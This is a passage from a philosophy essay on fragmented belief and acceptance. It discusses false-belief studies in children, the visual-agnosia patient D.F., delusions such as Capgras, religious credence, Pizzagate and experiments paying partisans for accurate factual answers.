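For the woman at the river, a table might list the engineers' report as available when she answers her neighbour but not when she sets off for work. We can test this by having the neighbour walk with her one morning and mention the report just as they reach the turning. If she had only failed to think of it, she should react like the man at the dead computer and cross the planks. If she says "Yes, I know" and carries on to the road bridge, she has the information available and something else is stopping her from crossing there.

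### Children who look in one place and name another

Research suggests that in young children, information can reach one task before another. In a standard false-belief task, a child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. Someone moves the object while the character is away, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. Most three-year-olds name the object's new location. Children usually begin to answer correctly at about four.

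Wendy Clements and Josef Perner (1994) recorded both where children looked and what they answered, in what Kaltefleiter (2022) counts as the first study of this kind. Children aged about two and a half to four and a half heard a story about Sam, a mouse who left his cheese in a box by one mouse hole and went to sleep. Another mouse then moved the cheese to a box by a second hole. When Sam woke up hungry, the experimenter wondered aloud where he would look, and a camera recorded which hole the child watched. She then asked the child directly. From shortly before their third birthday, most children looked towards the hole where Sam would expect his cheese, but many of them then said that he would go to the other hole.

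On a fragmented account, the child has some information about what Sam thinks, and it guides her eyes but not her answer. But she may have misunderstood the question. If she took it to mean "Where should Sam look?", her answer was correct and doesn't conflict with where she looked.

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) tested 56 infants aged 15 months, who were too young to answer questions. The infants saw a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. In those versions, the infants looked longer when she reached for the box that now contained the toy than when she reached for the one where she had left it. Researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Perner and Ted Ruffman replied in the same year that the infants might have learned only that people look for things where they last saw them, a rule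 an infant could use without any idea of what the woman believed.

Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) tested whether two-year-olds could predict an action from a false belief. In their films, a woman watches a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes, each below a window. She turns away, and the puppet removes the ball from the scene, so the children can't get the right answer by looking at where the ball is. When she turns back, a light and a sound signal that she is about to reach through a window. Most of the 20 children in the analysis looked towards the box where she would expect the ball to be.

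Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce this result in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Their team included two of the original researchers, and they used nearly the same films to test 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. After they excluded children under rules fixed in advance, 49 remained, of whom 22 looked first to the correct side, which is no better than chance.

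The failure does not show that two-year-olds can't understand false beliefs, because the films apparently don't lead many toddlers to predict the woman's actions at all. Even in a practice film, in which she had seen exactly where the ball was, only 49 of the 90 children with usable recordings looked to the right place before she reached. If so, the original study can't support the claim that toddlers know more than they can say.

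A larger collaboration, ManyBabies 2, tested something simpler than false belief. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) asked whether people's eye movements differ when they watch someone who knows where a thing is and someone who doesn't. The eye movements of 703 adults did, but those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ as the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to the goal of an action. The toddlers may not have grasped the difference between knowledge and ignorance, or they may have grasped it without showing it in their eye movements.

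None of these later studies repeated Clements and Perner's procedure, in which an adult prompts the child by wondering aloud. That procedure is also more relevant to fragmentation, because it compares two responses from the same child. The infant studies measured only looking, so even a perfect replication would have left us comparing where infants look with what older children say.

### A hand that can use what a speaker cannot report

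Stronger evidence comes from a woman known as D.F., who suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. She could no longer recognise shapes by sight, although she still saw colours and fine detail. David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and colleagues tested her with a slot they could turn to different angles. She couldn't describe the slot's angle and did badly when asked to hold up a card at the same angle, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. She also couldn't show the width of a block with her finger and thumb, but when she picked the block up, she opened her hand by the right amount before touching it.

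Elga and Rayo represent the information available to D.F. in a table with two rows, one for each task. The angle of the slot is available to her when she posts the card, but not when she has to indicate the angle. Milner and Goodale explained the difference by two pathways in the brain, one for recognition and one for controlling movement. Patients with optic ataxia tend to have the opposite difficulty, in that they can describe objects but reach for them inaccurately.

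Thomas Schenk (2012) suspected that D.F. relied on touch, since she could feel each block when she grasped it and correct her grip on the next attempt. He used a mirror to show her a block while she reached for a place where there was nothing to feel, and her grip no longer matched the block's width. Robert Whitwell and colleagues (2014) then put a real block behind the mirror but kept it the same width every time. Touch therefore gave her no information about the width of the block she was looking at, yet her grip matched that width again. She seems to need to touch something for her grasp to work normally, but touch does not supply the information about width.

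Evidence from people with healthy brains is weaker. A disc looks larger among small circles than among large ones. Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale (1995) found that this illusion had much less effect on how widely people opened their hands to pick up a disc than on their judgements of its size. Volker Franz and colleagues (2000) objected that people had judged size by comparing two discs, whose apparent sizes the illusion changed in opposite directions, but had reached for only one. When Franz and colleagues matched the tasks more closely, the illusion affected people's grip about as much as their judgements of size.

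Defenders of the two pathways suggested that people were steering their fingers around the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles. Karl Kopiske and colleagues (2016) tested 144 people in four laboratories and found that the illusion does affect grasping and that avoiding obstacles can't explain the effect. This is a good reason to doubt that most people's hands escape the illusion, but D.F.'s posting still differs from her reports.

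D.F.'s case is better evidence about information than about belief. The angle of the slot guides one movement of her hand, but as far as we know she can't use it to draw a conclusion, advise someone else or choose between two cards. Fodor would not count this information as a belief, because she can't use it as a premise. Dretske might say it resembles the magnet in the bacteria he discusses. When someone asks D.F. about the slot, she says she can't tell rather than making a false claim about it.

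Cycling comes closer to a real conflict between pieces of information. To turn right, a cyclist usually begins by steering slightly to the left. Elga and Rayo point out that every competent cyclist does this, but most say the opposite when they explain how to ride. One might reply that the cyclist has a skill and a false belief about it, rather than two conflicting pieces of information.

### Whether fragments explain anything

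With enough fragments, we could make sense of any behaviour. If a witness picked bearded men on Mondays and clean-shaven men on Tuesdays, we could give him a fragment for each day. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments only redescribe the conduct they are supposed to explain. On the theory, a person acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" just means that the fragment is guiding what the person does, we learn only that people act on a belief when they are disposed to act on it.

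Elga and Rayo want a table's rows to be specific enough to capture as much of a person's conduct as possible, but general enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. This rules out a row for every day of the week, but it doesn't settle exactly how specific the rows should be. Egan calls the problem urgent and unsolved.

The best protection is to state the conditions before we observe the behaviour. Suppose a psychologist finds people who can't think of a word that ends in "mt". She can use one row of the table to predict that they will refuse a quick bet that such a word exists, leave the answer blank in a crossword, and tell a friend that they don't know of one. She can use the other row to predict that they will accept "dreamt" without hesitation when they read it. Any of these predictions could be false. Someone who had claimed in 2007 that information about false beliefs guides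 toddlers' eyes in films like Southgate's would have been wrong about the toddlers tested in Copenhagen and Budapest. He could save the claim by adding a separate row for each laboratory, but this is what Norby complains about.

Norby replies that once psychologists have found out when a piece of information comes to mind, their findings are the whole explanation and we no longer need fragments. For example, someone may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until she sees the letters "Sal". He adds that even memories in the same part of the memory system can need different cues, so fragments don't match the divisions that psychologists have found. Elga and Rayo can accept this, because their tables don't describe how the mind stores information. With a theory of cues, we could predict when the man in the power cut will remember that computers need electricity, but not that he will then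 stay downstairs. To predict that, we also have to know what he wants and what other information he has available at that moment. A table brings these together, though psychologists still have to discover why each row is as it is.

Some failures to use information don't fit the theory of fragmentation well. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who doesn't notice that her move allows an easy checkmate. He finds fragmentation more promising than the idea that she imagined an impossible position, but still "a crude simplification". She may well have had the rules and the position of every piece in mind together, but not worked out what followed. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* therefore separates fragmentation from a rival account of why people can't always access information they have.

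Norby also asks how fragmentation can distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose a friend says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass and talk about "the man with the gold tooth" for the rest of the conversation. You are acting as if the tooth were gold, just as Lewis acted on the train as if the railway ran north–south. If acting on a claim in some situations were enough for belief, you would believe that the tooth is gold.

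Elga and Rayo can reply that you have too few of the usual dispositions, since you wouldn't tell the police to look for gold. But Lewis's belief about the railway also guided only part of what he did, and they don't say exactly how many dispositions are enough. A clearer difference is that you know, and could say, that you are going along with your friend's description, and you can stop whenever you like, whereas Lewis didn't know he had a second map.

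## Accepted premises and delusions

Going along with a friend's mistake about a gold tooth is a minor case of acceptance, but acceptance can also guide large decisions. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) describes a man planning a building project who has to decide whether to do all the work at once or in two stages. Each contractor can give him only a range of prices. To be careful, he assumes that every price will be at the top of its range when he works out whether he can afford to do everything now. He would not assume this if he were betting on the actual total.

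The man's budget therefore depends on a premise he doesn't believe. Someone who saw only the budget would wrongly conclude that he expects to pay the top prices.

### Premises for a purpose

Loyalty can also lead people to accept what they don't believe. In another of Bratman's cases, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime, and the evidence against him is strong. The man takes his friend's innocence for granted when he plans a dinner party, and invites him, but he would not take it for granted if he were on the jury. People also need to accept some premises to plan at all. A soldier writes in a letter one morning that he doubts he will live through the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to make it.

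People can also believe something without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Bratman's example of a woman who is about to climb onto her roof and believes that her ladder is stable. She doesn't treat its stability as settled until she has tested it, because a fall would be so bad and checking ladders is a good general policy.

The woman at the river might likewise believe that the footbridge is safe but not accept this when she chooses her route. However, the climber knows what check would satisfy her and carries it out. Engineers have already checked the footbridge, and the woman has read their report. If she can't say what further check she is waiting for, the ladder example is a poor model for her detour.

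In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher Jonathan Cohen defined accepting a claim as having a policy of including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context. He regarded belief as an involuntary disposition that comes in degrees, and acceptance as voluntary and all-or-nothing. He also asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. If a judge tells the jury to disregard a confession, a juror may be unable to stop believing that the defendant is guilty. But she can leave the confession out of her premises, conclude that the remaining evidence doesn't prove his guilt, and vote to acquit.

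Bas van Fraassen applied the distinction to science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account, a physicist can accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist. She need only believe that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it says about observable things is true, including things that nobody ever observes. She also commits herself to using the theory's concepts to deal with any new phenomena. Unlike her belief, which may be false, this commitment is neither true nor false, though it may prove unproductive.

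### Telling acceptance from belief

The usual test is whether the person can adopt the state by deciding to. The builder can work with the top prices tonight and the average prices tomorrow, but he can't choose to believe either set. Blake Roeber's *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* explains that this contrast is meant to hold even if nobody has free will, because we could still raise an arm at will but not believe at will. Roeber doubts that belief is always involuntary. He thinks someone may be able to believe a claim at will if her evidence makes it reasonable either to believe it or to suspend judgement. Some acceptances are also hardly optional, like the soldier's, since he can't plan his afternoon without assuming that he will be alive for it.

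Bratman put more weight on context. It can be reasonable to accept a friend's innocence at dinner and not in court, but it isn't normally reasonable to believe it in only one of those places. This is a claim about what is reasonable, and people's actual beliefs may still vary with context. Lewis's beliefs about which way was north depended on whether he was in the street or on the train, and Weatherson thinks that beliefs normally change with the stakes. So a state that changes with the situation need not be an acceptance. If the person knows that she is changing her premises and can say why, that is better evidence of acceptance.

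Acceptance also differs from belief in how it relates to truth. Someone who learns that her belief is false should give it up. The builder accepts his premise to avoid running out of money, and it can serve that purpose even if it is false, so he has not made a mistake if the final bill is lower than he assumed.

This difference matters for theories on which practical stakes affect what we believe. According to one theory of self-deception, people require more evidence before they believe something if believing it falsely would have bad consequences. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, argues that the theory probably describes acceptance rather than belief. If he is right, the danger of a fall makes the climber want more evidence before she relies on the ladder, but may not change her opinion of it.

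### Whether the stakes explain the same cases

Paglieri argues in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain Bratman's cases. The builder thinks very high costs are unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid financial trouble, which is enough to make him cautious.

Suppose the builder has $80,000 and thinks the work will most likely cost $75,000, but his credence that it will cost more than $80,000 is 0.2. Running out of money halfway through would cost him another $50,000, while splitting the project would add only $4,000. If he does everything at once, his expected loss is 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000, which is more than $4,000, so he should split the project. With the same credences, he should still bet on a total of about $75,000, so he doesn't need a separate premise that prices will be at the top of the range.

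The ladder can be explained in the same way as the footbridge. Even a very small doubt justifies caution when a fall would be so bad and caution takes so little effort.

Paglieri explains the case of the accused friend by a change of motive. As a host, the man wants to be loyal, and as a juror he wants to reach a true verdict, but his credence in his friend's guilt can be the same in both roles. The soldier carries on because he wants to do his duty. We could add that his plans for the afternoon matter only if he is alive to carry them out, so he loses nothing by making them even if he expects to die. Paglieri also divides van Fraassen's acceptance of a theory into a belief that the theory is empirically adequate and a commitment to work with it. He regards "acceptance" as convenient shorthand for both.

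The juror who disregards the confession is harder to explain by credences and stakes. She will not use the confession, however certain it makes her that the defendant is guilty. We can explain this by her desire to obey the judge, but obeying requires her to reason without something she believes, which is what Cohen meant by a policy about premises.

A fixed premise also saves calculation for the people with limited resources whom Bratman describes. This suggests a way to test the two explanations against each other. Suppose the contractors tell the builder that a total above $80,000 is much less likely than he thought, and his credence in it falls to 0.01. The expected loss from doing everything at once is now only $500, so he will go ahead if he weighs the odds. If his policy is to plan on the top prices, he will still split the project, at least until he reconsiders the policy. Acceptance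 helps explain this second kind of behavior. If he changes his plan whenever the odds justify it, Paglieri's explanation is simpler.

### Capgras delusion and double bookkeeping

The builder acts on his premise but would say, if asked, that he doesn't believe it. Some people with delusions do the opposite, insisting that something is true while acting in many ways as if it were not.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a false belief about external reality that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. The definition excludes beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture, such as articles of religious faith. It classifies delusions as beliefs, but philosophers disagree about whether they are.

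A woman with Capgras delusion might say that an impostor who looks exactly like her husband has taken his place. Most people's bodies respond more strongly to a familiar face than to a stranger's, but those of people with Capgras delusion don't. The psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that the familiar person therefore seems wrong to them, and that they explain this by supposing that the person is an impostor or a robot. But people with damage to a particular area at the front of the brain also lack this stronger response, and they don't develop the delusion. Many researchers infer that a second factor is involved, but disagree about whether it is biased reasoning or a failure to give up the idea when evidence counts against it.

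If a woman believed that a stranger had taken her husband's place, we would expect her to call the police and ask where her husband was. Some people with Capgras delusion, who hold beliefs of this kind, do act on them, and a few have attacked the supposed impostor. Others keep living with the supposed impostor and make little effort to find the person they believe is missing.

Psychiatrists use the term double bookkeeping when a patient's conduct is inconsistent with a stated delusion. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) mentions two classic examples. A woman claims to be the queen but doesn't behave like royalty, and a man claims that the nurses want to poison him but eats the food they bring.

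### Whether delusions are beliefs

Those who deny that delusions are beliefs usually argue that beliefs respond to evidence and guide action, and that delusions do neither. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe a young woman who said that she was dead. She agreed that dead people don't usually move or talk and that she was doing both, but she didn't change her mind. Another woman remained sure that a man loved her and meant to propose, even after he told her on the telephone that he didn't love her and could barely remember who she was.

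Gregory Currie proposed in 2000 that people with such delusions mistake their imaginings for beliefs. This would explain why they are sincere, since they think they believe what they say. It would also explain why their delusions depend so little on evidence and have so little effect on what they do. We can imagine that we are dead without having any evidence for it or acting as if it were true.

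Currie has to explain how a person could make this mistake about her own mind. If Evans was right, someone who wants to know whether she believes that her husband is an impostor will consider whether he is one. If she concludes that he is, she has made a judgement, not just imagined something. Currie could reply that the person identifies her state in another way, such as by how vivid it is or how often it comes to mind.

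Frankish would class some delusions as acceptances, which a patient uses as premises in conscious reasoning without having the lower-level belief. That fits a woman who defends her claim to be queen in conversation and ignores it elsewhere. It fits the man in the hospital less well, because if he consciously reasoned about lunch from the premise that his food is poisoned, he would not eat it. Patients also don't seem able to drop their delusions at will, the way the builder can drop his assumption about prices.

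Bortolotti and Miyazono defend the view that delusions are beliefs. People have left their families, moved to other cities and abandoned their studies because of delusions. Many ordinary beliefs resist evidence as delusions do, such as prejudices and flattering opinions of ourselves, and people often fail to act on what they sincerely say. Bortolotti and Miyazono also point out that schizophrenia reduces motivation. A patient may believe people are plotting against him and intend to escape, but never act on that intention.

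Low motivation is a good explanation of some failures to act. It may explain why a man doesn't search for the wife he believes is missing, and we can check this by seeing whether he also fails to act on his ordinary beliefs. It doesn't explain why a man eats food that he says is poisoned, because leaving it on the plate would take less effort. He may be too hungry to care, or his conviction may be weaker at lunchtime than when he talks to his doctor. If neither is true, his eating is strong evidence that he doesn't fully believe what he says.

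Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defended a similar position in 2005, using Schwitzgebel's account of belief. A believer has the usual dispositions only if other things are equal, and for someone with Capgras delusion they are far from equal. Her experience of her husband and some of her emotions are abnormal. Bayne and Pacherie therefore excuse many of her failures to act as a believer would, as we excuse the man who doesn't tell his guest about the beer. Schwitzgebel is less willing to excuse them, and regards many delusions as in-between cases. Andy Egan suggests that some delusions are a distinct kind of state, partly like belief and partly like imagination.

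Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "belief", though how often patients act on their delusions is a question of fact. If we reserve the word for states that respond to evidence and guide action, many ordinary convictions won't count as beliefs either. We can use it more broadly, but then we still have to say how much a state must influence conduct to count.

### How often patients act on their delusions

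For most of the twentieth century, psychiatrists thought that patients rarely acted on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler wrote in 1924 that patients who said they were dogs did not bark. *Acting on delusions. I* (Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) looked for data behind this consensus and found very little.

Researchers interviewed 83 adults with delusions who had recently entered psychiatric hospitals in London. Each patient identified a main delusion and answered questions about what they had done because of it in the past month. The researchers counted things patients had stopped doing as well as things they had done. 60% reported at least one action, although the paper's abstract says half, and 20% reported three or more. About a third had tried to prevent what they feared, and a similar proportion had stopped meeting friends. Nearly a fifth had hit someone.

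Interviewers who had not been told what the patients had said also spoke to relatives or other informants for 59 of the patients. Four clinicians then judged whether the behaviour the informants described fitted the patients' delusions. They found a probable or definite link to the main delusion for about half of the patients, and to at least one delusion for 77%.

The two methods did not pick out the same people. A 22-year-old woman believed people were using occult powers to harm her, but said she had done nothing about it. Her parents reported that she had attacked them and her sister, climbed out of a window to escape, and complained to the police about the parents' diabolic powers. A 30-year-old woman believed people in her neighbourhood were impostors, and said she had asked them who they really were and looked for somewhere else to live. Her sister had seen none of this and had noticed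 only that the woman used certain shops and ate food for diabetics, although she was not diabetic.

Informants also miss actions that look normal. One patient wore a green tie because he thought it would protect him from the IRA. Other delusions don't suggest any particular action. One patient believed that thoughts entered his mind "from spaces in the air". The clinicians could not say what someone with that belief should do, so they counted him as not having acted on it.

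These limits suggest that the true rate may be higher, as Wessely and colleagues thought, but it may also be lower. People often enter hospital because of something they have done, so new inpatients may act on their delusions more than other patients do. The clinicians knew what each patient believed when they looked for a match, and a patient with several delusions gave them several chances to find one. The study would have been more convincing if the clinicians had also tried to match each patient's behaviour with a different patient's delusions, to see how often a link appeared by chance.

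Later studies have found similar rates. *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia* reports that 60.71% of its participants acted on their delusions, and cites a figure of 66.2% from other research. Borisova, Kopeyko and colleagues (2021), in *Delusional disorders with religious content*, found destructive behaviour connected with the delusion in 47.1% of 70 inpatients with schizophrenia and religious delusions. They counted only destructive behaviour, so their figure leaves out any patients who acted on their delusions only in other ways.

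Wessely and colleagues found that patients were significantly more likely to act on a main delusion of persecution than on other main delusions. We would expect this if delusions combine with desires as beliefs do, since nearly everyone wants to escape an enemy, while it is less clear what someone who thinks she is the queen needs to do. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* describes other actions that closely fit patients' delusions. Patients who think they have a physical illness go from doctor to doctor, and patients who think insects have infested their skin may cut themselves to get the insects out.

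In a companion paper, *Acting on delusions. II* (1993), Alec Buchanan and colleagues asked which features of a delusion were associated with acting on it. Patients who reported acting on a delusion were more likely to have looked for evidence for it, and to become less sure of it when the interviewer challenged it. They were also more likely to say that it made them sad, frightened or anxious. So the delusions that patients reported acting on also tended to respond more to evidence, whereas Currie and others find that delusions neither guide action nor respond to evidence. But these associations disappeared when the researchers used informants' accounts of what patients had done instead of the patients' own. Patients who talk readily about their delusions may simply report more of everything the interviewer asks about.

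The studies count against Currie's proposal as a general account of delusions. If most patients act on a delusion within a month, often in ways that make sense given what they want, their delusions guide action much as we expect beliefs to. Bortolotti, Bayne and Pacherie therefore have grounds to say that double bookkeeping is less typical than Bleuler supposed.

The same figures are compatible with Schwitzgebel's view, because a patient counts as having acted on his delusion if he does a single thing that fits it. The man who thinks the nurses are poisoning him would count if he wrote one letter of complaint, even if he ate every meal they brought him. To choose between the two views, researchers would have to record how each patient behaves on many occasions when the delusion is relevant, including those when he ignores it.

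## Statements of faith and political loyalty

A patient with the delusion that she is the queen usually has no one who shares it. Worshippers say together that the dead will rise, and saying it helps make each of them part of the group. People also state political claims partly to belong, so they may have good reason to make either kind of statement whether or not it guides anything else they do.

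### Loyalty and lying

A statement can show that someone belongs to a group only if outsiders are unlikely to make it. Saying that rivers run downhill doesn't show loyalty, because anyone would say it. A claim that outsiders think absurd works better, because anyone who makes it in public risks their ridicule. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser argues that beliefs can be signals too, since a person who holds her group's view will usually express it more convincingly than someone who is pretending.

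On the usual definition, a liar says something she believes to be false and wants her listener to believe it. A Muscovite who praises Stalin's purges to stay alive is lying. But a football supporter who sings that her club is the greatest in the world isn't lying, because she doesn't expect to change the visiting supporters' minds and hasn't privately concluded that other clubs are better.

Someone may also recite a creed, feel that it is true, and rarely reason from it afterwards. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks much religious belief is like this. In Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part II*, he distinguishes his position from the cynical view that believers only pretend. If he is right, we can't learn what guides these people just by confirming they are sincere.

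### Leopards that keep the fasts

The Dorze of southern Ethiopia told the anthropologist Dan Sperber that the leopard is a Christian animal and keeps the fasts of the Ethiopian church, whose members eat no meat on Wednesdays and Fridays. But the Dorze guarded their livestock as carefully on those days as on any other.

Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, explains such cases by dividing beliefs into two kinds. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and effortless inference. We usually have no reasons for them in mind, and Sperber writes in *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* (Cognition and Culture) that we experience them as plain knowledge of fact. A herder who sees a leopard near his goats has an intuitive belief that they are in danger.

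We hold a reflective belief because of something else we believe, either an argument for it or a belief about its source. The herder believes that his elders say leopards fast, and that what his elders say is true. The claim about leopards is embedded in these beliefs like a quotation in a sentence, so he can hold it without being sure what it means for a leopard to fast, and without comparing it with what he knows about leopards and goats.

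Reflective beliefs can be secular, and some of them affect conduct. Most people who believe that E = mc² learned it from teachers and could not use it to work anything out. But a patient who has no idea how a tablet works may believe it will help her because she trusts her doctor, and so take it every day. Her belief is also reflective, yet it guides what she does. Sperber's distinction therefore explains how a belief can have little effect on conduct, but we can't use it to identify which beliefs those will be.

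### Factual belief and religious credence

Van Leeuwen thinks that the difference lies in the attitude itself. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, uses "religious credence" for an attitude closer to imagining than to ordinary belief. (His term has nothing to do with credence as a number from 0 to 1.) In his example from Philosophy Talk's *Working for Faith* (2019), many Christians' belief that Jesus is alive works differently in their minds from their belief that the golfer Tiger Woods is alive. He gives three marks of factual belief:

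- It guides people in every practical setting. Children who pretend that a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie, in an example that WGBH (2014) describes, still know not to bite it.
- It governs what they infer when they adopt other attitudes. Someone who imagines keeping a cat on Pluto will assume that the cat needs food.
- It is vulnerable to evidence. A woman who sees that her car has gone from the drive stops believing that it is there, even if she would like to go on believing it.

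Van Leeuwen argues that religious credences generally lack these features. For the first, he draws on a study by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris (2008) of the Vezo, a people of Madagascar. Vezo adults heard a story about a man who had died, then answered questions such as whether he could still hear and whether he remembered his wife's name. They credited him with more abilities if the story had mentioned his tomb and his family's duties to the dead than if it had described only his death. Deepak Malhotra (2010) found something similar among bidders in online charity auctions. Religious people responded more than others to an appeal to bid again for charity, but only on days when they went to worship.

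Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996) found that the doctrine people professed about God did not govern how they understood a story about him. Participants said that God can attend to everything at once. But when they recalled a story in which God saves a drowning boy while answering another prayer elsewhere, they tended to remember God finishing with one prayer before turning to the next.

According to Van Leeuwen, religious credences also have three distinctive features. People feel that holding them is part of being good, which they don't feel about believing that their car is in the drive. People also elaborate on them freely, as when a worshipper decides what God would like her to wear without having evidence or feeling that she needs any. Finally, people change them more readily on the word of a special authority, such as a prophet, than in response to ordinary evidence.

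In his later book, Van Leeuwen treats religious credence as one type of "groupish" belief, which people hold partly because it makes them members of a group. Political convictions can also be groupish. Groupish belief resembles acceptance, but a worshipper would say that she believes, whereas Bratman's builder knows, and would say, that he is only assuming prices will be high.

### Strange content or a different attitude

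Levy replies in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* that the same failures occur with nonreligious beliefs. People who have studied evolution at college often draw conclusions that contradict it. Physical scientists accepted more false explanations, such as that trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe, when Deborah Kelemen and colleagues (2013) asked them to judge quickly. We wouldn't conclude from this that the scientists only make believe that trees have no such purpose.

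Levy thinks the explanation is fluency, or how easily we process a claim. Some claims are hard to process because they are hard to imagine or have few connections with the rest of what we think. When we are busy or nothing reminds us of these claims, we fall back on ideas that come more easily. Levy (2017) adds that fluency doesn't depend on whether a claim is religious. A God who attends to everything at once is hard to imagine, but so are many claims in physics. Religious beliefs can also guide conduct outside church, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion for doctrinal reasons and may die as a result.

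Van Leeuwen (2017), in *Two paradigms for religious representation*, replies that Levy has misunderstood what he means by factual belief, and that Levy's theory doesn't fit much of the research on religion. Many researchers think beliefs in gods and spirits spread because people easily imagine an unseen person watching them. If so, these beliefs' having so little effect can't generally be explained by their being hard to keep in mind. Van Leeuwen compares Levy's believer to a physicist with a theory that is hard to keep in mind, and his own believer to children in a playground.

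A physicist who makes a mistake because she is hurried will correct it when she has time and a colleague points it out, but a child who is reminded that the cookie is Play-Doh has nothing to correct, because she knew it all along. On Levy's account, then, a Dorze herder who has a whole evening to plan, and whose friend mentions that tomorrow is a fast day, ought to see that his goats are safer. If he agrees that leopards fast but posts the usual guard anyway, fluency doesn't explain why. His low confidence might, since guarding the goats for a night is worthwhile even if leopards very probably fast.

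Levy and Van Leeuwen now disagree less than their titles suggest. In *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, Levy (2024) claims that content explains the odd behaviour of professed beliefs in many cases but "far from all". In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy (2024) allows that some people who profess bizarre things are signalling, that others are mistaken about their own minds, and that still others may have a belief that is reasonable for them, given what people they trust have told them. Van Leeuwen doesn't think that every believer is like the children in the playground. A review of his book *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023) contrasts people who are like those children with true believers, who have only one map of the world, with God's creation built into it. The reviewer points out that Van Leeuwen gives no systematic evidence of how many people belong to each group.

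### The pizzeria in Washington

In 2016 a story spread among supporters of Donald Trump that Hillary Clinton was helping to run a child-trafficking ring from the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Edgar Welch, who believed the story, known as Pizzagate, drove 350 miles from North Carolina to rescue the children and burst into the restaurant with a loaded assault rifle. He found no captives, and the restaurant has no basement. Kuper (2021), in *Steven Pinker and the problem with rationality*, notes that Welch was atypical, since millions of people who claimed to believe the story did nothing. One only left a one-star review, complaining that the pizza was "incredibly undercooked" and that suspicious men had stared at the writer's son.

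Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who has worked with Sperber, uses the contrast between Welch and the reviewer to distinguish intuitive from reflective beliefs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that intuitive beliefs guide our actions and reflective beliefs generally don't. Welch planned his day around the children he believed were in the basement. The reviewer supposedly thought children were held captive at the restaurant, yet he took his own child there and rated it on the same scale as a place with slow service. If we go by his plans and evaluations, he did not think the story was true.

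Fear could be another explanation, but only for some of this behavior. It could explain why people don't storm a building full of criminals, but it hardly explains why they don't make an anonymous telephone call, and a frightened reviewer should have kept their son at home.

Many people may have had a low credence in the story, but that explains why they didn't call the police only if they thought it almost certainly false. Suppose that leaving the children there is 10,000 times as bad as the trouble of calling, and that a call has only a 1% chance of freeing them. Someone should then call if her credence exceeds 1 ÷ (0.01 × 10,000), which is 0.01. In an Economist/YouGov poll of December 2016, 46% of Trump voters said it was definitely or probably true that leaked emails from Clinton's campaign talked about paedophilia and human trafficking. "Probably" leaves room for doubt, and a person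 could agree with that statement without thinking that there were children in that particular basement. But someone who thinks the story almost certainly false shouldn't say it is probably true.

Believers may also have left it to others to act. A believer might assume that someone had already told the police, but then we would expect her to look out for news of arrests and to be horrified when none came. Or she might assume that the police were in on the plot, which would give her no reason to call them but every reason to warn parents in the neighbourhood. Each assumption explains some of the missing behaviour, but we would need several at once to explain all of it.

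The evidence is less clear than Mercier's contrast suggests. The reviewer may have been joking, or may never have visited the restaurant. Welch was also not the only person who acted, since the staff received many threats. Those threats could have come from people who believed the staff were harming children, or from people who simply hated Clinton and her friends. *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (Hugo Mercier and Sacha Altay, 2022) questions whether widespread false beliefs cause as much damage as people fear. People may sometimes adopt a false belief to justify what they already want to do.

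Pizzagate is also awkward for an explanation that appeals to content. The claim isn't hard to imagine, and both Welch and the reviewer professed it, but only Welch acted on it. Levy could say that the story was more closely connected with the rest of what Welch thought, but that would be a fact about Welch's mind rather than the story's content.

### Paying partisans to be right

Democrats and Republicans give different answers even to basic factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. If they know the right answer and give the wrong one out of loyalty, a small reward for accuracy should bring their answers closer together.

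Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested whether payment changes partisans' answers to factual questions in two experiments. In the first, as Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) explains, one group answered questions without payment, and another answered the same questions with each correct answer improving their chances in a raffle for an Amazon gift card. The second experiment paid some participants for correct answers and others for either a correct answer or an admission that they didn't know. An early version of the paper, which Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013) quotes, reports that payment for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. When participants could also earn something by saying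 "don't know", the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

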